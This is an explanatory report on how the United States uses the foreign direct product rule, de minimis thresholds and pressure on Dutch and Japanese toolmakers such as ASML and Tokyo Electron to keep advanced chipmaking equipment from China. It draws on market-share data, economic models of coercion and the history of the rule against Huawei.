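# The foreign direct product rule and United States pressure on allied suppliers of chipmaking equipment

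## Background: chipmaking machines, the firms that sell them and how a US export licence works

The foreign direct product rule extends US export licensing to goods that foreign companies make abroad with American technology, software or equipment. The US government uses the rule, and the threat of it, to try to stop China from buying the machines that make advanced computer chips. American companies sell many of these machines. Dutch and Japanese companies sell others, some of which have no American equivalent, and American and Japanese companies compete in several product lines.

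In October 2022 the United States banned the sale of advanced chipmaking tools to Chinese companies. YMTC, China's leading maker of flash memory, then could not get tools it had already paid for, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's 3D NAND leader YMTC gradually switching to homegrown chipmaking tools*. Suppose one of those tools was an etching machine from the American firm Lam Research. The Japanese firm Tokyo Electron sells competing machines, and Japan had no such ban at the time. If Tokyo Electron filled the order, YMTC would get its production line, Lam would lose the sale, and the American ban would have changed little except which company supplied the machine. When a supplier in one country makes a sale that a supplier in another country is not allowed to make, it is called backfilling.

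According to *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, an early 2023 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, China would probably need decades to replace the American machines on its own, but might need only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. That help could come from a firm that does not yet have a competing machine to sell. Dutch and Japanese firms had mostly stayed out of the product lines that American firms dominate, because developing a competing machine would cost billions of dollars for a small share of the market. If American firms left the Chinese market, the same investment might be profitable.

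"Decades" now looks too long for some kinds of machine. Within about two years of the ban, YMTC was moving part of its production to Chinese etching and deposition equipment, Tom's Hardware reports, though it still relied on Lam and the Dutch firm ASML for key tools. The House Select Committee on the CCP found in *Selling the Forges of the Future*, published in October 2025, that as American controls tightened, toolmakers outside the United States substantially increased their revenue from Chinese companies under US restrictions. Some of that increase may not be backfilling, since it may include lithography machines, which the big American toolmakers do not sell.

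### How a factory makes a chip

A chip starts as part of a wafer, a thin polished disc of very pure silicon, usually 300 millimetres across. The factory, or "fab", builds circuits on the wafer in dozens of layers, repeating much the same steps for each. *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing* (Li, 2023), an introduction on ASML's website, describes most of these steps.

First a deposition machine lays down a thin film of conducting, insulating or semiconducting material on the wafer. Another machine coats the film with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical. A lithography machine then shines ultraviolet light through a plate carrying the circuit pattern, and lenses or mirrors shrink the pattern and focus it on the resist. The fab washes away the resist that the light has weakened, and an etching machine uses gases or chemical baths to cut the pattern into the material underneath.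 For some layers, a machine also bombards the silicon with charged atoms to adjust how well it conducts. Between steps, cleaning machines remove leftover resist and stray particles, and inspection machines check whether each pattern is in the right place.

The whole process takes thousands of steps and can last more than three months, after which a diamond saw cuts the wafer into individual chips. A fab needs every type of machine in the cycle. Without etchers, for example, it can't make chips even if its lithography is excellent. A group of countries can therefore, in principle, stop a fab if they control all the suppliers of the machines for any one step.

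### EUV, immersion DUV and AI chips

Lithography determines how small a chip's transistors (its switches) can be, and shorter wavelengths of light generally print finer detail. CSIS divides the machines into five generations. The oldest, called I-line, was already common in the mid-1980s. Three generations of deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines followed, and the last, immersion DUV, dates from the mid-2000s. It uses light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre) and holds a layer of purified water between the lens and the wafer, which sharpens the image.

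Only ASML makes the fifth generation, extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), a think-tank paper that argues for tighter controls, describes how a laser vaporises 50,000 droplets of tin a second to produce light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm. Almost all materials absorb this light, so the machine steers it with extremely precise mirrors instead of lenses. Each machine has over 100,000 parts and costs $150 million to $400 million.

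AI developers want chips with small transistors because more fit on each chip and the same computing takes less electricity and space. These savings matter a great deal to a company that trains a large model on thousands of processors running together. The industry labels each generation of manufacturing with a "node", a figure in nanometres that only roughly matches any physical dimension. A lower figure means a more advanced generation. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an American advisory body, judged chips at 16 nm and below to be the most useful for advanced AI. It recommended that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan refuse China EUV and immersion DUV machines. The American rules of October 2022 used the same 16 nm threshold for processors.

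The commission included the older machine because a fab can use immersion DUV to print much finer patterns than a single exposure allows. In a technique called multi-patterning, the fab splits a fine pattern into several coarser ones and prints them in turn on the same layer. A 7 nm processor goes through more than 80 lithography steps, and analysts at the American Enterprise Institute estimate that a fab without EUV must print the dozen or so most critical layers two to four times each. They also estimate that Chinese fabs use one and a half to two times as many machine hours per wafer as TSMC, the Taiwanese contract chipmaker, does with EUV.

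SMIC, China's most advanced maker of processors, sold 7 nm chips in 2022 without owning an EUV machine. The same analysts cite estimates that its 5 nm process costs 40 to 50 per cent more than TSMC's equivalent, and that as few as a fifth of the chips work. Those numbers would be ruinous for a commercial fab. SMIC and its main customer Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip-design company, have accepted the cost of making advanced chips without EUV, which is why so much of the argument between Washington and its allies concerns immersion DUV machines as well as EUV.

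### The firms

Nine companies matter most. The House Select Committee on the CCP estimates that the five largest (ASML, Tokyo Electron, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA) account for at least four fifths of world sales of chipmaking equipment.

| Firm | Home country | Main machines |
|---|---|---|
| ASML | Netherlands | Lithography, including every EUV machine |
| ASM International | Netherlands | Deposition |
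| Tokyo Electron | Japan | Resist coating and developing, etching, deposition, cleaning |
| Nikon | Japan | Lithography, up to immersion DUV |
| Canon | Japan | Lithography, older types |
| Screen | Japan | Cleaning |
| Applied Materials | United States | Most types, but not lithography or resist coating |
| Lam Research | United States | Etching, deposition, cleaning |
| KLA | United States | Inspection and measurement |

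In etching, deposition and cleaning, American firms have direct Japanese or Dutch competitors, and the United States needs those competitors to limit their sales when its own firms do. In lithography, none of the main suppliers is American, so the United States has no machines of its own to withhold. It depends on the Dutch and Japanese governments to restrict sales, or on some legal claim over their companies' products.

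A buyer also depends on the seller for years after a sale. Immersion DUV machines need specialised maintenance about every six months, according to the American Enterprise Institute, and ASML's own engineers often do it on site in China. A government that wants to weaken a fab can therefore restrict servicing (maintenance, spare parts, software updates and engineers' visits) as well as sales of new machines.

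### How a US export licence works

An American company that wants to ship a chipmaking machine to China has to check the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules that set out which civilian and dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) need an export licence, and for which buyers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office in the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the EAR. A licence is BIS's permission to make a particular sale, and most ordinary goods do not need one.

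CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* sets out several things that can trigger the licence requirement. The machine may be on the Commerce Control List, BIS's catalogue of sensitive goods. The buyer may be on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that sellers need a licence to supply. For most of these organisations, the requirement covers everything subject to the EAR, including goods that are not on the Control List. Even if neither the machine nor the buyer is listed, BIS may restrict the intended use, such as making advanced chips in China. Since October 2022, American citizens and companies have also needed a licence to support advanced chip production in China, including by servicing machines, even when the work involves no American goods.

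An exporter that needs a licence may still be able to get one. BIS reviews some applications case by case. It reviews others under a presumption of denial, which means officials will refuse unless the applicant persuades them to make an exception. CSIS treats a presumption of denial as a ban in practice.

The October 2022 rules controlled machines both by type and by what the buyer's fab made. They identified 11 types of machine that are useful only for advanced chips and required a licence to send one to any buyer in China. Chinese-owned companies faced a presumption of denial, while companies from trusted countries with fabs in China got case-by-case review. For a much longer list of machines that can make either old or new chips, the rules required a licence only if the particular fab made advanced ones. CSIS gives the example of SMIC, whose 14 nm fabs faced a presumption of denial on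 both groups of machine, while its 28 nm fabs could still buy the general-purpose ones. The same etcher could thus be legal in one SMIC building and forbidden in another, so the rules depend heavily on what the seller and BIS know about each building.

The Entity List is a separate control, and its effect depends heavily on the licensing policy that applies to each listed firm. Knowing that a Chinese firm is on the list is therefore little guide to what it can still buy. BIS listed SMIC in December 2020 but with a permissive policy, and the House committee found that it later granted licences for sales of chipmaking equipment to the company.

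US export licensing also applies to goods after they leave the country. A reexport is a shipment between two foreign countries over which the United States still claims jurisdiction. If Lam sells an etcher to a dealer in Singapore and the dealer sends it on to a fab in China, the second shipment can need a BIS licence, just as a direct shipment from the United States would. If a licence is required and the dealer ships without one, it breaks US law even though it is acting outside the United States.

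American export controls are harder to apply to an etching machine that Tokyo Electron ships from a Japanese factory to China, because the machine was never in the United States. American officials claim authority over such machines through the foreign direct product rule. However, *The United States Announces Export Controls* (2023), a survey in the *American Journal of International Law*, warned that ASML, ASM International and Tokyo Electron could develop equipment that does not rely on American technology and sell it to China outside the rule, which would make the American controls ineffective. Cooperation from the Dutch and Japanese governments was therefore critical.

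### Why the existing international body could not do the job

Governments already had a forum for agreeing on export controls, the Wassenaar Arrangement, which succeeded the Western bloc's Cold War committee on trade with communist countries. It maintains common lists of weapons and dual-use goods, which members put into force through their own laws. The commitments are political and not legally binding, as the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI notes.

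Members take every decision by consensus, so any one government can block an addition to the lists. Russia is a member, and after it invaded Ukraine, another member, in 2022, it was unlikely to help the United States restrict China. The process was already slow. CSIS reports that members can usually add items only once a year, and that a new entry can take up to three years under favourable conditions. Meanwhile, Chinese chipmakers were buying equipment as fast as they could because they expected new controls.

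Even without Russia, the United States would have had trouble using the Arrangement for the controls it wanted against China, because the Arrangement's founding document rules out measures "directed against any state or group of states". American and European officials discussed a "Wassenaar minus one", in which like-minded countries would adopt the same controls through national law and leave Russia out. CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* traces that debate to a US-EU meeting in January 2024. By then the United States had already approached the Dutch and Japanese governments directly and reached an informal understanding with both.

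### Timeline, 2018 to December 2026

The entries for 2019 and 2020 follow the *American Journal of International Law* survey, and those for 2023 and 2024 draw mainly on CSIS.

- 2018: Congress passes the Export Control Reform Act, which writes into statute export powers that had rested on emergency legislation.
- 2019: BIS adds Huawei to the Entity List in May. The Dutch government, under American pressure, stops licensing EUV sales to China.
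- 2020: BIS amends the foreign direct product rule as it applies to Huawei in August and adds SMIC to the Entity List in December.
- 7 October 2022: BIS restricts exports to China of advanced chips and of the equipment to make them.
- 2023: The United States, the Netherlands and Japan reach their understanding in January. The Dutch government issues a licensing rule for chipmaking equipment in June, and Japan begins licensing 23 categories of equipment in July, the month given in TrendForce's *USMCA Enters Annual Review*.
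- 2024: The Netherlands widens its controls in September. On 2 December BIS adds 140 companies to the Entity List and expands the foreign direct product rule.
- April to July 2026: Members of Congress from both parties put forward the MATCH Act, which would extend American controls to allied equipment if allies do not adopt comparable ones within 150 days. By mid-July the bill is set to join the Senate's annual defence bill, according to Senator Banks's office's *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026).
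- 5 December 2026: Congress is still working to attach the MATCH Act to the defence bill, with a final vote expected before the year-end recess, according to 葉 (2026), in *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*.

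## Working out which suppliers must withhold

American officials have long expected China to take its orders elsewhere if the United States acts alone. After the October 2022 rules came out, one official told Reuters that they would lose effect over time unless other countries joined. In December 2024, according to CSIS, then Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said she had to "make damn sure China can't just buy this stuff from Japan or Korea" or from Europe.

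A tariff doesn't have this problem to the same degree, because a large importer can do damage alone. If the United States taxes Chinese washing machines, Chinese manufacturers sell fewer to Americans or cut their prices. They can sell more in other countries, but new buyers usually want a discount. If Europe adds a tariff, the damage grows roughly in proportion to the size of the European market. A government also collects revenue from its tariff.

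Whether a refusal to sell works depends heavily on the countries that don't join it. If half the world's sellers refuse, a Chinese fab needs only one seller in the other half with a suitable machine and enough capacity to deliver it. A government therefore has to know who else could fill the order before it refuses.

### Listing the suppliers

The list has to be made separately for each narrow type of machine, because a supplier's share of the whole market doesn't show whether it can be replaced. ASML is the only company that sells EUV machines, yet it earned only about a fifth of the world market in 2025 ($27.5 billion of $136.2 billion), according to TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025*.

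For each type of machine, officials need to know which firms can supply it, how large each firm's share is, how long a fab would take to switch to another firm's version, and which parts and services the machine needs after delivery.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calculated most of the shares below from revenue that toolmakers report to TechInsights. The coating figure is Tokyo Electron's own share, from Envalith's *Tokyo Electron Limited Full-Year Earnings Call Flash Report* (2026), a research note that the company requested. For inspection machines, the table gives a ranking instead of a percentage. *Applied Materials Lost Share Across Key Semiconductor Equipment Markets in 2025*, by the market analyst Castellano (2026), describes KLA as dominant in inspection, and the House Select Committee on the CCP names Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron as KLA's competitors.

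| Machine type | Share of world sales | Year | Governments whose firms would have to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography, all types | Netherlands 79%, Japan 17% | 2024 | Netherlands and Japan |
| EUV lithography | Netherlands 100% | 2025 | Netherlands |
| Dry etching (with gases) | United States 59%, Japan 29%, China 11% | 2024 | United States and Japan |
| Deposition | United States 61%, Japan 15%, Netherlands 11%, China 7% | 2024 | United States, Japan and Netherlands |
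| Resist coating and developing | Japan at least 91% | 2025 | Japan |
| Inspection and measurement | United States first, through KLA | 2025 | United States and Japan |

These are shares of world sales, and CSET's data do not record where each machine went. Chinese toolmakers sell mostly at home, so Chinese fabs probably buy more than 11 per cent of their dry etchers from them. The House committee cites an estimate that Chinese firms had 3.2 per cent of the world equipment market in 2023 but 14 per cent of China's.

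ETO, the CSET project that publishes the figures, assigns each firm the nationality of its ultimate parent company. Mattson Technology, for example, is based in the United States and makes machines that strip leftover resist off wafers. Beijing E-Town, a Chinese investor, bought it in 2016, so CSET counts its sales as Chinese. Officials would want to know both who owns a firm and where its factory is, because the country a machine is shipped from has the most direct legal power to block the export.

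Market shares for broad categories of equipment can also obscure which suppliers would have to withhold. American firms hold 61 per cent of the market for deposition equipment, but 86 per cent for physical vapour deposition, one of the main techniques, where Chinese firms hold another 10 per cent. If Washington wanted to deny China only physical vapour deposition machines, it would need little help from its allies.

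The United States presses Dutch and Japanese suppliers to withhold equipment because the machines that China finds hardest to copy are mostly ones that American companies don't sell. A fab needs every step, but dominating the market for one step's tools gives little leverage if newcomers can learn to build them. ETO's *Beyond TSMC and EUV* reports that Singapore holds 98 per cent of the market for integrated assembly tools, and recommends considering each tool's complexity as well as its market share. In physical vapour deposition, the Chinese firm NAURA went from 1 per cent of the world market to 10 per cent in five years, while Chinese firms gained almost nothing in lithography.

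Even when another supplier is willing to sell, a fab needs time to switch machines. It has to run test wafers, adjust its process and confirm that as many chips work as before. The Machine Behind AI's *Semiconductor Equipment*, an online chapter with no named author, estimates that this takes two to four years for a new tool in a leading-edge fab. That figure is rough, and a fab that already runs Tokyo Electron etchers beside Lam's can presumably shift orders between them much faster. But a ban may still delay the buyer by a couple of years, even if another supplier eventually provides the machines.

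### Parts and servicing

The search for suppliers has to include the companies that make parts for the machines as well as those that assemble them. ASML buys all its lenses, mirrors and other critical optics from one German company, Carl Zeiss SMT, and told investors in its 2024 annual report that without Zeiss it would effectively have to stop doing business. Trumpf is its only supplier of lasers for EUV, and the Swiss firm VAT makes about three quarters of the vacuum valves used in chipmaking machines. The table lists no large toolmaker from Germany or Switzerland, but a Chinese company trying to build its own machines would want to buy parts from both countries.

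Other parts matter because they wear out, such as the laser in a DUV lithography machine. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that an ASML engineer replaces the laser, but the new one usually comes from Cymer, which ASML owns, or Gigaphoton in Japan. A government that stops ASML's engineers from visiting a fab therefore has to decide whether Gigaphoton may still ship lasers to that fab.

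Some experts think that advanced Chinese fabs would lose the use of their foreign machines within a year if servicing stopped, but ChinaTalk doubts it. Most of the engineers servicing ASML and Tokyo Electron machines in China are local hires or subcontractors, who could keep doing the work for higher pay after the companies left. Parts would be harder to replace than people, though unauthorised vendors already sell copies of some, and RSLaser, a Beijing company, might be able to supply lasers. If ChinaTalk is right, it is as important for the makers of spare parts to withhold as for the firms that send the engineers.

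### What it costs a buyer to lose suppliers

Economists have a standard way to estimate the harm when some suppliers withdraw. Suppose a fab buys etchers from several firms whose machines are similar but not identical. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily the fab moves between them. If σ is 4 and one firm's price rises by 1 per cent relative to another's, the fab shifts its relative purchases by about 4 per cent. The fab's cost for a given amount of etching is then:

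P = (a₁p₁^(1−σ) + a₂p₂^(1−σ) + …)^(1/(1−σ))

Each p is a firm's price, and each a reflects how useful the fab finds that firm's machines. Each term's fraction of the sum in brackets equals that firm's share of the fab's spending. If firms with a combined share s stop selling, the sum falls to (1 − s) of its old value, and the fab's cost goes up by a factor of:

(1 − s)^(−1/(σ − 1))

*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) builds a measure of national power from this expression. It sets σ to 6 for traded goods in general and to 1.78 for financial services, where alternatives are hard to find. The table adds 4 as an illustrative middle value.

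| Share of supply withdrawn | Cost multiplier, σ = 6 | σ = 4 | σ = 1.78 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.15 | 1.26 | 2.43 |
| 85% | 1.46 | 1.88 | 11.4 |
| 90% | 1.58 | 2.15 | 19.1 |
| 95% | 1.82 | 2.71 | 46.6 |
| 99% | 2.51 | 4.64 | 367 |

With σ at 4, the buyer's cost rises by only 26 per cent if suppliers with half the market withdraw, and slightly more than doubles if suppliers with 90 per cent do. Going from 90 to 99 per cent adds more than twice as much cost as the first 90 points did. This calculation assumes that the remaining sellers don't raise their prices. The buyer's cost rises because the remaining sellers' machines suit some jobs less well, so the buyer gets less out of each dollar.

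CSET's market shares for dry etching give a rough idea of how much an ally adds. At σ = 4, the multiplier is 1.35 if only American firms withhold. If Japanese firms join them, the coalition has 88 per cent of the market and the multiplier rises to 2.03. More allies couldn't raise it much further, because Chinese firms hold most of the remaining share. In lithography as a whole, the multiplier is 1.00 if only the United States withholds, 1.68 if only the Netherlands does, and 2.92 if the Netherlands and Japan both do.

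The formula assumes that the remaining sellers can expand as much as the buyer wants at constant prices. A large firm might come close. Tokyo Electron, for example, told investors in April 2026 that it had cut delivery times from four or five months to three or four. But a firm with 2 per cent of the market can't equip all of China next year, so in the short run a small holdout weakens a ban less than the table implies. The buyer also needs time to rearrange its purchases, and Clayton and colleagues say their calculation concerns the medium run. Since a fab may need years to qualify a new machine, σ is probably low just after a ban and rises later, so the harm would be greatest at the start and then fade.

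### When there is no substitute

As σ falls towards 1, the exponent in the formula grows without limit. At 1 the buyer needs something from every supplier, and losing even a tiny one is as bad as losing them all. The steps in a fab are like this, because no number of extra etchers will make up for a missing lithography machine. So the formula makes sense only for suppliers of the same type of machine.

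For EUV, s is 100 per cent, so the formula gives an infinite cost whatever the value of σ. China's actual loss is finite because a fab such as SMIC's can fall back on multi-patterning with immersion DUV machines. The cost of that workaround caps the harm from withholding EUV, but only while China has working immersion DUV machines. A government that withholds a machine with no rival therefore also has to list the suppliers for the next-best method.

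### Adding countries to a coalition

The idea that trade gives one country power over another goes back at least to the economist Albert Hirschman, who studied Nazi Germany's trade with its neighbours in a 1945 book. Hirschman observed that both sides can gain from trade while one of them would suffer far more if it stopped. Clayton and colleagues make this measurable with a model in which a "hegemon", a country powerful enough to coerce others, threatens to cut off the inputs it controls unless a foreign firm or government does what it asks. The target gives in only if complying would hurt it less than losing the inputs, so the hegemon can demand no more than the target would lose from a cut-off.

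American controls on chipmaking equipment differ slightly from the case in the model. Washington wants SMIC to go without the machines, and is not offering to resume sales if SMIC changes its behaviour. SMIC's loss therefore measures the damage the policy does rather than the size of a concession. But when the United States presses the Netherlands or Japan to join the controls, it is making exactly the sort of threat the model describes.

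Clayton and colleagues calculate each country's loss twice, first assuming that only the United States withholds its inputs and then assuming that its allies do too. The allies include Japan, Taiwan, South Korea and the euro area, which includes the Netherlands. The coalition has more power than the United States alone, partly because it is bigger but also because it controls nearly the whole supply of some inputs. In finance, it often supplies more than 80 or 90 per cent of what a target country buys from abroad. Clayton and colleagues add that recruiting one more financial centre, such as Singapore, would increase American power considerably.

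The target can use the same arithmetic. *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (2026), an article by the three economists for an IMF magazine, compares a hegemon that controls 95 per cent of an input with one that controls 85 per cent. The target has almost no other source in the first case but has real alternatives in the second, where the hegemon's leverage dissipates quickly. Most of the benefit to the target comes as a rival supplier grows from 1 per cent of the market to 10 per cent, and further growth matters less and less.

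Their estimates do not cover chipmaking equipment separately. They group together all goods and all services outside finance, which can hide a monopoly on a single machine. Unlike the simple multiplier, their complete measure includes the target's ability to switch to its own producers. Hegemons have less power over large countries with a lot of domestic industry, and China is the clearest example. *Economic Power in International Trade* (2026) complements this approach by starting from the world trade network, with substitution among the suppliers of each input, to explain why some countries can do lopsided damage.

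### Why each supplier is tempted to sell

These calculations don't explain why a country would stay in the coalition. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer described a related problem, set on a low, round island where each resident owns a slice of land and builds the stretch of sea wall in front of it. The sea comes in over the lowest stretch, so everyone's safety depends on whoever builds least. Hirshleifer called this a "weakest link" public good. He was fairly optimistic about it, because a resident who builds a low wall is flooded too, so has a good reason to match the neighbours.

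Export denial has the same weak point, but the incentive to keep selling is often stronger. A supplier that does so is less safe, as on the island, but it also earns money from the sales. In an invented example, countries A and B have companies that sell similar etchers to China. If both sell, competition holds prices down and each country earns 4. A country that sells alone takes the whole market, charges more and earns 12. If both withhold, neither earns anything from China, but each gets a security benefit that it values at 6. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

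| | B withholds | B sells |
|---|---|---|
| A withholds | 6, 6 | 0, 12 |
| A sells | 12, 0 | 4, 4 |

If B sells, A gains 4 by selling too. If B withholds, A gains 6 by selling, since it gets 12 instead of 6. So A is more tempted to sell when B withholds. The same holds for B, so both countries sell and earn 4 each, though both would prefer the 6 they would each get if both withheld. The temptation grows faster with more suppliers. If five equal firms share Chinese sales worth 100, each gets 20. As firms withdraw one by one, those remaining can get 25 each, then 33, then 50, and the last firm can get all 100.

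The outcome depends heavily on how much the governments value security. If each valued the joint ban at 15, A would withhold as long as it trusted B to do so, because 15 is more than 12. Reassurance might then be enough to hold the coalition together, as on Hirshleifer's island. If each valued the ban at 6, reassurance would not help, because A would want to sell even if it were certain that B would not. Allied governments that doubt the American account of the danger are in this second position, and might agree to a ban in principle but still let their companies sell.

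The United States can try to change the payoffs. In this example, either a penalty of more than 6 for selling or a reward of more than 6 for withholding would make withholding the better choice for the lone seller. A paper by Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) in *Econometrica* analyses how a hegemon can act as an enforcer in this way. The hegemon threatens to cut off several relationships at once, which lets other parties rely on promises they could not otherwise enforce.

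China can make offers too. *Bystander on the Fence* (2026) models a contest in which a sanctioning country and its target bid at the same time for a third country's cooperation. The sanctioner can offer at most the total it and the bystander would gain together, minus what it could get by acting alone. To win, it has to match the payment to the bystander that would leave the target as badly off as the sanctioner wants. The sanctioner can sometimes reach its goal even if the bystander never joins, because the target has to give up so much to keep the bystander out. For instance, if China had to pay a Japanese toolmaker far above the normal price, the extra cost would itself inflict part of the harm the sanction was meant to cause.

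### ASML and Tokyo Electron

In EUV lithography, the payoff table has only one country, the Netherlands. ASML has no rival that could pick up a sale it refuses, and its own sales don't become more valuable when other suppliers hold back. The Netherlands still gives up the revenue, but it doesn't have to worry that Japan will collect it. The United States needed to persuade only the Dutch government, which has refused to license EUV sales to China since 2019. Immersion DUV is more complicated because Nikon also sells those machines. If the Netherlands banned their sale to China and Japan did not, Nikon could win customers that it has been losing to ASML for years.

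Tokyo Electron has 91 per cent of the market for coating and developing machines, which makes it nearly as hard to replace as ASML, and neither Applied Materials nor Lam competes with it in that market. Japan can therefore withhold these machines with little fear of losing the business to an ally. In dry etching, however, Tokyo Electron had a 23 per cent share in 2025 and competes with both American firms. If Japan withholds etching machines while the United States does not, Lam gets the orders, and if the United States withholds first, Tokyo Electron is tempted to take them.

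World market shares don't show Tokyo Electron gaining by giving in to that temptation. Its share of the etching equipment market fell by about 0.9 percentage points in 2025, which Envalith attributes mainly to the company's mix of customers and to regulations that shifted delivery dates. CSET found that Japan, like every other country except China, lost share in dry etching between 2019 and 2024. But a company's world share would not reveal increased sales in China if they were offset by losses in Taiwan or South Korea. The toolmakers' own figures for China, on which the House committee based its finding about sales to restricted companies, are a better guide.

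## Claiming legal power over a machine made abroad

If Tokyo Electron wants to fill an order that Lam must refuse, BIS can stop it only if the machine is "subject to the EAR", meaning that BIS has jurisdiction over it. Everything inside the United States is subject to the EAR, and so is anything of American origin, wherever it is. An etcher that Tokyo Electron builds in Japan falls into neither category, but BIS can still claim jurisdiction over it in two ways. Under the de minimis rule, officials count the American parts and software inside the machine. Under the foreign direct product rule, jurisdiction depends on how the machine or its parts were made, so BIS can claim a machine that contains nothing American.

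The foreign direct product rule is a family of rules, each for a different combination of goods, buyers and countries. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the part of the regulations that defines the agency's jurisdiction, contained 13 of them in April 2026. The two that deal specifically with chipmaking equipment date from December 2024. The country-wide rule covers a short list of advanced machines going to any buyer in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The Footnote 5 rule covers a much longer list, but only when the machines are going to particular factories, mainly those that BIS has marked with Footnote 5 on the Entity List.

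### The test, step by step

An exporter first identifies the machine's code on the Commerce Control List, which assigns a code to each type of product. The codes for chipmaking machines begin with 3B. The country-wide rule covers about a dozen of these codes, including those for some advanced etching, deposition and lithography machines. The Footnote 5 rule covers most of the rest. If neither rule covers a machine's code, neither applies to the machine, even if American engineers designed every part of it.

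Next the exporter asks whether American technology or software produced the machine directly. "Technology" here means information, such as blueprints or process instructions. BIS's *Section 734.9 Foreign “Direct Product” Rules (FDPR)* (2024), a table of all the rules, defines a direct product as the "immediate product" of using the technology or software, which can be an object, a process or a service. If a Japanese company builds an etcher from American blueprints, the etcher is a direct product of those blueprints, but a chip that the etcher later helps to make is not, because it is one step further removed. The American technology must also fall under particular entries on the Control List. For machines under the country-wide rule, only two entries qualify at this step.

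A machine that isn't itself a direct product still qualifies if it was made by a plant, or a "major component" of a plant, that is a direct product of specified American technology or software. A major component is any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment, and BIS's *Foreign-Direct Product Rules* (2022) explains that equipment involved in any stage of production counts as essential. A single tester can therefore be enough, even one that a company in Germany or Japan built using the specified American technology.

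The two equipment rules include a test that the other foreign direct product rules lack. A machine qualifies if it contains something made in a plant outside the United States and that plant is a product of American technology, even if nothing in the toolmaker's own factory is. BIS says in a note that a chip is enough.

The exporter then checks the destination and the buyer. Under the country-wide rule, any destination in China qualifies. Under the Footnote 5 rule, a marked company must be the purchaser, an intermediary or the final user, or the machine must be going into equipment that such a company makes or orders. The rule also covers sales to an unmarked factory in China if it produces advanced processors or DRAM, the main type of computer memory. This last provision does not cover flash memory, which YMTC makes.

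Both rules apply only if the exporter has "knowledge" of the destination or buyer. The EAR defines knowledge to include awareness of a high probability that something is true, and BIS can infer that awareness when a company deliberately ignores warning signs or avoids finding out. An exporter therefore can't protect itself by not asking where a dealer plans to send an etcher. BIS can also settle the question by notifying a company that particular goods are subject to the EAR. The knowledge requirement covers where the machine is going but not how the chips inside it were made, so a toolmaker that has never investigated its chips may be selling a covered machine without realising it.

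A machine that meets these conditions is subject to the EAR, but it may not need a licence. BIS sets licence requirements separately, and it exempts exporters in certain allied countries from the requirements under the two equipment rules.

### The de minimis rule

Suppose a Japanese etching machine sells for $5 million. Under the ordinary de minimis rule, BIS has jurisdiction over its sale to China if controlled American parts and software make up more than 25 per cent of its value, so the maker can use up to $1.25 million worth without triggering the rule. Parts and software are "controlled" if they would themselves need a licence to go to the same destination. The threshold falls to 10 per cent for a few destinations, such as Iran and North Korea. A manufacturer slightly over the limit can get back under it by replacing a controlled American component with a German one.

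Staying below the threshold for American content doesn't protect a company from the foreign direct product rule, which is a separate test. The United States fined Bosch, the German engineering company, $47 million after it sold sensors to Huawei. According to 张 (2026), in *德国博世因向华为供货被美国罚了4700万美元*, Bosch's compliance staff advised in an internal email in August 2020 that products with less than 25 per cent American content were unrestricted, and nobody at the company reviewed that advice for four years.

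BIS has set the threshold at zero for some goods, including, in October 2023, certain immersion DUV lithography machines intended for advanced chip production. A single controlled American part then brought such a machine under US jurisdiction, unless the exporting country had put the same machine on its own control list. Japan had already done that, and the Netherlands did so in September 2024, so the zero threshold for these machines now has little practical effect.

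In December 2024 BIS added two more zero thresholds to match its new equipment rules. If a machine on either list contains even one American-made chip of a type on the Control List, it is subject to the EAR when it goes to the buyers that the corresponding rule covers. The new foreign direct product rules cover machines containing chips made outside the United States, so without the zero thresholds a toolmaker could have avoided the rules by buying American-made chips.

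### How the rule grew, from 1959 to 2022

The first foreign direct product rule dates from 1959 and covered foreign goods made with American technical data. Its modern successor applies only when both the American technology and the foreign product are sensitive for national security reasons and the product is going to one of a limited group of countries. It did not cover an ordinary smartphone processor made in Taiwan for a Chinese company.

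This became a problem for American officials when they tried to cut off Huawei. BIS put the company on the Entity List in May 2019 and added 46 foreign affiliates that August, as BIS (2026) recounts in its order against Bosch. But the listing restricted only goods subject to the EAR. Huawei designed its own processors and paid TSMC to make them in Taiwan. These chips were outside US jurisdiction, and TSMC kept supplying them for a year after the listing.

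On 15 May 2020 BIS issued a rule written for Huawei alone. It covered chips that a foreign factory made to Huawei's designs if the factory used certain American equipment. TSMC's factories used many machines from Applied Materials, Lam and KLA, so the rule covered all the chips it made for Huawei. In July TSMC told investors that it had taken no new orders from Huawei since the rule was announced and did not plan to ship anything to Huawei after 14 September, when a grace period ended.

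TSMC gave up Huawei's business, which had provided about 14 per cent of its revenue in 2019. Fighting the rule would have endangered the whole company, because North American customers had provided about 60 per cent of revenue and TSMC couldn't run an advanced factory without American machines and the parts and engineers to maintain them.

The May rule applied only to chips that Huawei had designed, so Huawei could still buy similar chips designed by other companies. BIS closed this gap on 17 August by dropping the design condition. The new version covered any item made with the specified American technology or equipment if Huawei was a party to the sale, or if the item would go into something that Huawei produced or bought. BIS marks the companies subject to this rule with Footnote 1 on the Entity List.

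The rule did not stop every TSMC chip from reaching Huawei. In 2024 TechInsights took apart one of Huawei's AI processors and found a chip that TSMC had made, apparently for another Chinese company. TSMC had obeyed the rule when Huawei ordered openly, but complying is much harder when another company places the order.

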